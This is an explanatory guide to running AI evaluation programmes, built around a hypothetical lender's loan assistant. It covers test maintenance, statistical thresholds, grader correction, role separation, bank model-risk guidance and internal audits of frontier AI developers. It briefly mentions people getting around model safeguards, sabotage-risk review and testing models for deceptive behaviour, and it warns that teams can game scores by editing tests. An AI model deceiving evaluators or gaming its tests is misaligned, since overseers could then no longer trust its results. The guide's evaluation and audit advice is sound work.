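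This advice suits R1 better than R2. Reading income is a capability, and the lender wants to know how well the assistant can do it. Citing a prohibited ground is a propensity, meaning how likely the system is to behave in a certain way, and the network's document excludes propensity evaluations. If the lender tuned the prompt until the bad explanations disappeared and then tested only that prompt on easy cases, it would learn little about the risk. For R2, the lender should test the settings that applicants will meet and include difficult cases. The NIST draft does mention worst-case measurement as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments.

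The network's document also leaves out red-teaming, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and human uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves what people can do. The omissions that matter most to the lender are how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results. The NIST draft does cover analysis and reporting, including uncertainty and qualified claims, but only for automated benchmarks, which Smith reports are less effective for subjective or changing tasks and for systems that work alongside people. Neither document would therefore be enough for an organisation that has to write its own tests and also search for attacks.

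Two groups that commented on the draft found further gaps. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives reliability too little attention. The researchers evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability had barely improved. They ran each task five times, because two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If the lender's assistant always fails on the same 20 income files, the lender can send that sort of application to an underwriter, but it can't tell which applications to send if the assistant fails on a different 20 each time.

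NFHA and 17 other organisations objected that the draft does not adequately explain how to test for discrimination. They asked NIST to cover both disparate treatment, where the system responds differently to otherwise identical inputs, and disparate impact, where outcomes differ between groups. They named lending among the priority areas for new benchmarks. Their objection also applies to the lender's suite, because R3 tests treatment but nothing in the matrix tests impact. A rule that rejects everyone with less than three years at one address could pass every paired test and still exclude recent immigrants far more often than other applicants. The lender would need to compare outcomes across a large set of realistic applications to detect this.

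Other guidance fills some of the gaps. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives; comments closed on 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on uplift, released in November and open for comment until 22 February. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute points to a companion post from Singapore on testing whole systems instead of models, and says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

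International standards are at an earlier stage. The ISO/IEC overview of AI testing mentioned earlier, part of the 42119 series, is a technical specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a broader standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which it intended to fit with ISO/IEC's current and future standards. The lender can use the 42119 series as a reference but must still write its own requirements and items.

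### Keeping the suite useful

A test suite loses value when its items leak, a problem researchers call contamination. A model may see the questions in training or find the answers during the test. Smith reports that the NIST draft treats internet access during a test as an especially important choice for this reason. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private. NIST applies the same idea in its own testing programme, AITE, which uses blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

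Keeping test questions private is harder when an organisation rents its model, because every test sends them to the supplier. The lender's contract should forbid the supplier from training on them. The lender should also keep the reference answers out of any folder the assistant can search. If the assistant does much better on old items than on new ones of the same difficulty, the lender should suspect a leak.

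Items can also become too easy, and the network then calls the evaluation saturated. If three candidate models all get 198 or more of the income items right, the lender needs harder items to choose between them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical method for estimating each item's difficulty, which could help a team decide which items to replace. Some items are worth keeping even when models score highly on them. The lender wants all 300 results on prohibited grounds to be correct every time, so those items remain useful for detecting any new failure, even if none occurs.

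Some test items are wrong. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in a customer-service benchmark distorted their measures of whether agents could predict their own failures. When they used only tasks with verified answers, those scores improved for almost every agent. An underwriter should therefore check the reference answer before a developer tries to fix the system, particularly when several different models give the same answer and it is marked wrong.

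Liang would turn every failure that escapes into service into a permanent test. This is a good default, but the suite will keep growing, and items may outlive the lending rules on which they depend. It seems better to keep a permanent test of each requirement while allowing individual items to change. The lender could adopt these rules:

- Add the original file for each serious failure in service, along with a few new variations, some of them hidden.
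- Move a hidden item to the open set once a developer has seen it, and write a replacement.
- Retire an item if the policy behind it has changed, if its answer has leaked, or if underwriters cannot agree on the answer.
- Never retire an item because the system fails it.
- Record who approved each change and why.

Without such rules, a team can improve its score by editing the test. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft applies Goodhart's law to AI evaluation: when a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure.

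Maintenance done in good faith also changes the score. Suppose the lender retires 40 income items that the assistant always gets right. The assistant's score falls from 189 out of 200 (94.5%) to 149 out of 160 (93.1%), although the assistant has not changed. The lender should run the old and new suites once on the same version of the assistant and use the new suite's result as the baseline for later comparisons.

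## Deciding whether a result passes

Deciding whether a test suite's score is good enough requires a threshold and an estimate of how far the score might be from the system's true performance. Miller argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that an evaluation is an experiment, but most language-model evaluations report a single number without a margin of error. All the lender's figures below are invented.

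### Where thresholds come from

One way to set a threshold is to start from the harm the organisation can tolerate. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a year, and its underwriters have time to find and correct about 500 wrong incomes. The lender could then require the assistant to state income correctly in at least 95% of applications.

Another way is to measure how well people do the same work. The lender could give its income files to underwriters who did not write the reference answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says such baselines help evaluators tell whether a score is strong or poor, but the baseline also has to be statistically sound. Two underwriters reading twenty files would not be enough.

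The lender can also require each new version to do at least as well as the last. This takes little extra work because the old scores already exist. But if the lender lets each release score one point below the last, the score can fall five points over five releases, so it should keep a fixed minimum as well.

The right threshold also depends on who checks the output. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. In their Princeton University comment to NIST, the researchers write that an agent with 90% accuracy, for example, may be suitable if a person reviews its work but inadequate if nobody does.

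The team should set the threshold before the run, since otherwise it can choose one that the system has already met. It should also decide whether just the score must reach the threshold, or the whole range of plausible values.

### Average scores and rules that must never fail

An average lets good results make up for bad ones. This is reasonable for income, where a wrong figure wastes some of an underwriter's time, but not for the rule against citing a prohibited ground. If one explanation gives an applicant's religion as the reason for refusal, 299 lawful explanations do not make up for it. For that rule, a single failure in the 300 items should stop the release, even if the same item passes on a second attempt.

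Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out when they average several measures of reliability into one score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. They compare this with American aviation, where the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

A clean result proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent items is (1 − r)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

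r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of items. The table shows how slowly the limit falls.

| Items, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 1,000 passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If the lender refuses 3,000 applicants a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 30 unlawful explanations a year. The real limit is somewhat higher than 1%, because 200 of the lender's 300 test items form 100 pairs of nearly identical files. If both files in a pair always behaved alike, the suite would contain only 200 independent items and the limit would be 1.5%. Testing alone can't show that the assistant never breaks the rule, so the lender also needs a filter or a human reader to catch the failures that its tests miss.

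### How much a score can prove

Suppose the assistant states income correctly in 190 of 200 files that its developers have not seen. The score is 95%, but another 200 files would probably give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that contains the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

The usual method takes the score p and the number of items n, and calculates

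p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the lender this gives 92.0% to 98.0%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the formula is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when every answer is right, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width.

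Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the centre is 94.2% and the margin is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. The lender has therefore not shown that the assistant meets a 95% requirement. It has not shown that the assistant falls short either.

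If the lender accepts any score of 95% or more, an assistant whose true rate is 93% will pass about one time in six. Requiring the whole interval to be at or above 95% protects applicants better, but the assistant would then need 197 correct answers out of 200, and one with a true rate of 97% would pass only about 15% of the time.

More items reduce both kinds of mistake. To have an 80% chance of showing that a system with true rate p₁ exceeds a requirement p₀, the lender needs approximately

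n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a requirement of 95% and a true rate of 97%, this comes to about 800 items. If the lender can't test that many, it should decide which mistake is worse. The stricter rule seems right where errors reach applicants, and the simpler rule may be enough where an underwriter will correct them.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the previous version got 180 of the same 200 items right and the new one got 190. If the lender treated these as separate tests, it would add the two variances to calculate the interval around the 5-point difference. That interval would run from −0.1 to +10.1 points, so there might have been no improvement.

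In a paired comparison, the lender checks both versions' results on each item. Difficult files that both versions fail are no evidence of which version is better, and pairing removes their effect. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 178 | 2 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 8 |

The lender scores each item +1 if only the new version was right, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 otherwise. It then calculates

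standard error = √(variance of the item differences / n) = √(0.0675/200) ≈ 1.8 points

The interval is now +1.4 to +8.6 points, so the new version is better on this evidence. But the same 190 correct answers don't show that the assistant meets the 95% requirement. The lender should also read the two files that only the old version got right, since they may reveal a regression.

Miller recommends pairing wherever possible because it makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by separating the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers. Repeating the questions reduces only the noise in the answers, but pairing can greatly reduce the noise due to the choice of questions when the same questions are hard for both models.

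When a supplier updates its model, the lender needs to know instead whether performance has stayed the same. Finding no significant difference does not establish this, because a small test may miss a real loss. The lender should decide beforehand how large a loss it could accept, say 2 points, and check that the whole interval for the change lies above −2. If the measured change is −0.5 points with an interval from −3.5 to +2.5, the lender cannot rule out an unacceptable loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes its limits in advance, and includes a test on two samples from the same model, where a difference would mean something is wrong with the measurement.

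### Repeated runs and related items

Running an item several times gives a better estimate of how the assistant handles that item, but it says nothing about other items. Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

where K is the number of runs per item. More runs reduce only the variance within an item. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, two runs per item cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

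This affects how small a change a suite can detect. In another of Miller's examples, a paired comparison on 198 items has an 80% chance of detecting a 13.2-point difference with one run per item, and a 7.5-point difference with ten. Detecting a 3-point difference would require about 969 items, assuming no variance within items. Most organisations could not write that many good items for each requirement, so they should be cautious about claiming small improvements.

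A common mistake is to count every run as a separate item. The lender's earlier test of explanations produced 200 results, but from only 40 applications that the assistant answered five times each. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's correction adds up the deviations from the average score within each cluster, squares each total, and then calculates

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared cluster totals)

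The lender's first version produced 187 acceptable explanations out of 200. If the 13 failures came from 13 different applications, the standard error is 1.5 points. If they came from three applications, with five, five and three failures, it is 3.7 points. Asking several questions about the same document also increases the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that correcting for this roughly tripled the standard error.

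Bowyer and colleagues object that even this correction gives unreliable intervals when there are few items, and they favour Bayesian methods for clustered data. A team without a statistician can still avoid the worst error by averaging the runs for each application and treating the 40 averages as the data.

### Running many checks at once

Suppose the lender runs 20 independent checks each month, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm is

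1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A team that keeps investigating false alarms will soon start to ignore alarms. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each raises an alarm only if a result that extreme would have less than a 0.25% chance of occurring when nothing is wrong. Holm's method is a little less strict. It orders the checks from the most surprising result to the least, then compares the probability of the first with 5%/20, the second with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out of the report.

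These corrections also make it easier to miss a real fault. They suit a search through many subgroups for signs of trouble, but the lender should not use them to excuse a broken must-never-fail rule.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at a release. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the team tries it on 20 new sets of items, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The lender should decide beforehand how many attempts to allow, and report all of them.

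### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

A score can describe performance on the items in the suite or on all the items that might have been in it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. If the lender wants to know whether the assistant can handle these 200 files, it needs benchmark accuracy, and the only uncertainty comes from the assistant giving different answers on different runs. It needs generalised accuracy to know how the assistant will handle next month's files, and that is less certain because the score also depends on which items the lender chose.

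The researchers tested 22 language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. They compared ordinary averages with generalised linear mixed models. In a simple model of this kind, the probability p of a correct answer depends on the ability of the language model and the easiness of the question:

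log(p/(1 − p)) = ability + easiness

The analyst assumes that the easiness of questions follows a bell curve and estimates that curve from the results. The fitted curve then represents the wider population of questions.

According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The intervals for generalised accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so two language models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. The ordinary standard error formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide.

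The mixed models also showed patterns that an average score doesn't. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly matched how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the argument questions, their answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

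Mixed models need more assumptions than averages do, although analysts can check some of those assumptions. Mixed models are probably most useful to organisations that test many models on the same items. A lender with one assistant can usually average the runs for each item and calculate the interval across items, which NIST accepts as valid for generalised accuracy.

Neither method helps if the suite has a different mix of cases from real life. Suppose the assistant gets 109 of 110 typical applications right, 45 of 50 edge cases, and 36 of 40 variations on past failures. Its overall score is 95%. If 95% of real applications are typical and the rest resemble the edge cases, its expected accuracy in service is

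0.95 × 109/110 + 0.05 × 45/50 ≈ 98.6%

The lender should therefore report the groups separately, and say which population its threshold refers to.

### Reliability across runs

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures because systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. They divide reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changes in the input or surroundings, the system's ability to predict its own failures, and safety. To measure consistency of outcomes, they run every task several times, find the success rate p for each task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

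Suppose two assistants are both 80% accurate over five runs. One gets the same 80% of files right every time, so its consistency is 1. The other gets each file right four times out of five, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If each run is independent, the second assistant has a 33% chance of getting a given file right five times in a row. An applicant's outcome may therefore depend on which run the lender uses.

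The consistency measure should always appear beside accuracy, because an assistant that was wrong every time would also score 1. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few runs. A task on which the system succeeds half the time should score 0, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They still found the gap between accuracy and reliability that they had reported to NIST. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and many models handled technical faults well but did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. The study used only two benchmarks, with one arrangement of tools and prompts for each, so the findings may not hold for other products. The lender still has good reason to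 set a separate threshold for consistency before it lets the assistant act without review.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

So far the calculations have assumed that the grader is always right. A language model that grades explanations will make mistakes, and more items will not remove them. Suppose the lender's grader flags 8% of explanations as bad. Underwriters have checked its work on a labelled sample, and found that it catches 90% of bad explanations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If r is the true share of bad explanations, the grader should flag

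0.90r + 0.05(1 − r)

Setting this equal to 0.08 and solving for r gives

r = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 3.5%

More than half of the flagged explanations are therefore probably good. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model graders.

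The correction assumes that the underwriters' labels are right and that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new explanations as it did on the labelled sample. The labelled sample can have a different proportion of bad explanations from the new set, so the lender can add old failures to it. But if the new version's explanations are more fluent and their mistakes are harder to spot, the 90% figure no longer applies.

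The error rates are also only estimates. Suppose the grader read 1,000 new explanations, and the underwriters had labelled 100 bad explanations and 1,000 good ones. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from all three groups, and a simple version of their formula gives an interval of 1.0% to 6.0%. With only 100 good explanations labelled, the interval would run from 0 to almost 9%. When failures are rare, the lender most needs to know how often its grader flags good explanations.

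Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass rule. If the lender will tolerate 5% bad explanations, a system exactly at that limit would make the grader flag

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.05 = 9.25%

of them. The rule then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, to keep the chance of passing a bad system at about 5%. With the larger labelled sample, the limit falls to about 7.4%. The grader flagged 8%, so the assistant does not pass, even though the best estimate of its failure rate is 3.5%.

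Underwriters might do better by reading the 1,000 new explanations themselves. If they found 35 bad ones, the Wilson interval would be 2.5% to 4.8%, and the assistant would pass. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. A grader that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels, although one grader was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

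A grader is therefore most attractive when the lender can reuse one labelled sample for many later runs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the danger of doing so. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but one grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. When Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, the corrected result put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader separately on each model and reporting

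J = share of bad outputs caught − share of good outputs wrongly flagged

The correction divides by J, so a value near zero, such as Gemma's 0.09 in the biology case, magnifies every error. The lender's J is much higher, at 0.85. The lender should have underwriters label a fresh sample from each new version, and make a weaker claim if the grader's error rates have changed.

No formula can correct the results of a grader that misses almost every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns and, in one batch, reported no failures. A report of zero failures from such a grader does not limit how high the true failure rate could be, so people have to read some of the outputs it passed.

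The choice of grader can also matter more than the number of items. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Using three graders and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Averaging will not correct a mistake that all the graders share, so Messing also recommends comparing their grades with human labels. The lender could try several graders on a small labelled sample before choosing one for its release tests.

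## Who owns the tests, the results and the decision

In informal testing, one person often writes the test, runs it, judges the answer and releases the new version. That person has little reason to look hard for faults in their own work, and nobody else can tell whether they did. A standing programme separates six jobs: owning the test suite, owning the system, running the test, validating the result independently, accepting the remaining risk and auditing the process.

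The lender might assign them as follows. The table includes a column for refusals because a tester or validator who can't refuse anything can't stop a bad release.

| Job | Who at the lender | Must do | May refuse | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite owner | Senior underwriter | Keep the items, reference answers and scoring rules correct | To drop or loosen an item because the assistant fails it | Each version of the suite |
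| System owner | Product manager for the assistant | Record what the system contains, repair faults, and track how often underwriters overrule it | To put forward a version they think unsafe, even if it passes | The version submitted for testing |
| Tester | Test engineer | Run the suite as written and report every run | To test a version that is still changing | The run record |
| Validator | Analyst in the risk department | Check the suite, the grading and the result, and run some extra tests | To clear a version for use | The validation report |
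| Risk acceptor | Head of lending | Set thresholds, and decide whether to release, hold back or accept a known failure | To release any version | The decision, with reasons |
| Auditor | Internal auditor, who reports to the board | Check that the others follow the procedure | To write tests or approve releases | The audit report |

A small lender may not have six people for these roles, so the suite owner could also run the tests. But the validator should not own the system, and the auditor should hold none of the other roles.

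The head of lending gains from a quick release, so the lender should limit which test failures that person can accept alone. Here the chief risk officer, who manages the validator, must agree to any exception. Nobody may accept a failure that breaks the rule against citing a prohibited ground, since that would mean knowingly sending out unlawful explanations.

### One failed test, from result to decision

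Suppose the supplier will withdraw the lender's current model in four weeks, and the team tests the replacement. One requirement is that explanations name the fact that decided the case, with a threshold of 95 out of 100. The new version scores 88. The tester files the result and does not run the suite again in the hope of a better score. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The suite owner first checks whether the test is at fault. Two of the 12 failures are good explanations whose wording the grader did not recognise. The suite owner corrects the grader's instructions and has it score all 100 explanations again, because rechecking only the failures could raise the score but not lower it. In the second scoring, the grader also fails a bad explanation that it had passed before, so the corrected score is 89.

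The system owner then looks for the cause. Eight of the 11 remaining failures are among the suite's 20 joint applications. The assistant tends to name a fact about the first applicant even when the second applicant's debts decided the case.

If the developers can fix the prompt in time, the system owner submits a new version. The tester replaces the joint applications the developers have studied with new ones and runs the whole suite. The new version scores 97. The validator reads a sample of the explanations and clears the version, and the head of lending signs the release.

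If the repair fails, the head of lending can refuse the release. The old model will still become unavailable, so underwriters will have to write the explanations until a later version passes. That is practical only if the lender has kept enough underwriters who can do it.

The lender could instead grant a 30-day exception, during which the assistant would write explanations for single applicants only and underwriters would write the rest. The head of lending would sign a note recording the failure, the reason for accepting it, the limits on use, the person responsible for the repair and the end date. The chief risk officer would countersign it.

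The validator is wary of the evidence for single applicants. The assistant got 77 of their 80 explanations right, but the team picked out this group after seeing the results, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 99%. The exception therefore also requires an underwriter to read 50 of these explanations every week. On day 31 the assistant stops writing explanations unless a new version has passed. Repeatedly renewing the exception would in effect lower the threshold, so any renewal should go to the board.

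### The three lines model and bank model-risk management

Many large organisations divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line runs the business and owns its risks. The second, made up of risk and compliance specialists, sets limits and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks both. At the lender, the suite owner, system owner, tester and head of lending belong to the first line, the validator and chief risk officer to the second, and the auditor to the third.

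In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out a similar division in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The model's owner in the business was responsible for its use and performance, and for getting it validated. Control staff managed the validation and could restrict the model's use. They could also grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedure, subject to safeguards such as a deadline and limits on use. The lender's 30-day exception follows the same pattern.

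The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. At the lender, a validator whose bonus depended on releases would have the wrong incentives, one who had never read a loan file would lack competence, and one whose reports went unanswered would lack influence.

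Complaints from a model's users cannot replace this challenge, because users are less likely to question results that benefit them. A loan officer paid per loan would probably report wrong refusals much sooner than wrong approvals.

The regulators said validators should generally not develop or use the model, or have a stake in the verdict. Separate reporting lines could support this independence, but the regulators judged it by what validators did and the results. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. This would suit a small lender, whose validator could focus on the cases the developers had not thought to test.

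In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 document with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance retains effective challenge, and validation still generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

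The new guidance is looser in other respects. In 2011 the regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model and its use. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

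The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It may cover a bank's conventional credit-scoring model, but it does not cover an assistant that reads the score and writes a recommendation. The bank has to use its own risk management to choose controls for the assistant, even though generative and agentic systems are probably the hardest to validate.

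The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Its main principle is that stronger controls and more independent validation may be appropriate as the consequences of failure grow. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need closer control than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, the lender's assistant would need more independent checking if it sent refusals directly to applicants than if an underwriter approved each one.

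Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists measures a bank might take, including naming accountable executives and an owner for each use, giving someone the authority to approve a system at important stages, and reporting exceptions to controls. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, although their existing legal duties still apply. EU law, by contrast, makes accountability a binding duty for providers of high-risk systems.

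Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### Central teams, product teams and shared platforms

An organisation with several AI products also has to decide which department tests them. A central evaluation team brings scarce specialists together, applies the same methods to every product and has less reason to favour any of them. The bank regulators' argument about incentives supports this arrangement. However, a central team can file warnings that nobody acts on, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out.

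OpenAI had a central team for catastrophic risks, called Preparedness. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, the company dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups, which raised concerns about weaker oversight. The change could bring risk work closer to the people who build the models, but it may leave nobody responsible for the risks as a whole.

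Product teams can instead own their tests. They know what the product should do and can fix a fault as soon as they find it. The Microsoft teams that Nahar and colleagues interviewed largely worked this way, but they often improvised the measurements that a central board relied on to approve releases.

Anthropic reports in its engineering guide that it tried several ways of maintaining tests. The most effective was for dedicated evaluation teams to own the shared infrastructure while domain experts and product teams wrote most of the tests and ran them. This way, the people who can recognise a wrong answer write the tests without each having to build their own tools. But product teams are still testing their own work, so an important release also needs an independent validator.

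These accounts don't show how many faults each arrangement caught or missed, so the choice depends mainly on the organisation's size. The lender has only one assistant, so it doesn't need a platform. Its underwriters can write the test items, and an engineer can maintain the software that runs them. With ten AI products, shared software would probably save more work than it created. The Federal Reserve and OCC let each department keep its own inventory of models but required one party to maintain an inventory for the whole firm, which is a useful rule for larger organisations.

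### Designing an internal audit

Internal auditors check that other people are doing their jobs, and should not have to repeat the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers of the most capable models could organise this. Outside evaluators already test particular capabilities, and security certificates cover particular controls, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone checks how these companies manage risk as a whole. They based their analysis on auditing standards and cases from other industries, and did not test their proposals at a company.

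Model-level audits examine whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour and whether its safeguards work. System-level audits cover the controls around the model, such as access restrictions, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits check whether the right people make decisions with the right information.

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance-level audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. The credit-reporting company Equifax, for example, had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet failed to patch known vulnerabilities. Auditing all three levels is expensive, but makes it more likely that one audit will find what another has missed.

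The proposal for model-level audits partly conflicts with bank practice. In 2011 the regulators said that internal audit should not duplicate validation, and that audit staff who validated models should not assess the overall framework. A developer that followed this guidance and had auditors rerun its capability tests would need different auditors to judge its testing programme.

Gomez and colleagues then compare three ways to staff the function, including an in-house team and an outside firm. An in-house team knows the company and can examine secrets without sharing them externally, but outsiders may see it as the company checking itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting.

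The researchers favour a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in outside specialists. This takes more coordination, but lets the company keep its most sensitive material with its own staff. A company can change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a mixed one and then a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

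In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. But major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues think annual reviews suit governance and stable controls, while fast-changing areas may need half-yearly or quarterly ones. They suggest using frequent audits selectively because they take time away from safety work.

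After an incident or a sudden change, a company could order an unscheduled review, but this would take six to eight weeks, which could be half the time between two releases. Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls automatically, is faster and interrupts staff less, but it is expensive to build and someone has to check that software.

The last choice is how much the auditors may see. The researchers distinguish four kinds of information.

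| Information | Examples | What it helps an auditor establish | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide | Low |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documents, test methods | Whether the controls are well designed | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
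| Technical | Test results, system logs, model weights | Whether the technical controls work and how the model behaves | Highest |

Auditors can judge only the design of the controls if they have no information about how the controls operate. The lender's auditor might read a good procedure for exceptions without learning that the head of lending had signed three exceptions after the release.

Companies can limit the security risk without refusing access altogether. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk mainly through written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions. This let METR judge where the evidence was strong or limited without inspecting most of the sensitive material. OpenAI gave the evaluation company Apollo Research access to the internal reasoning of two models to test for deceptive behaviour, but restricted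 the duration and rate of use. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who still cannot see enough should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

The lender's auditor is unlikely to get the weights of a rented model, but would rarely need them. The assistant's logs, prompts and test results should be enough to check whether the lender followed its own rules.

### Who decides at frontier developers

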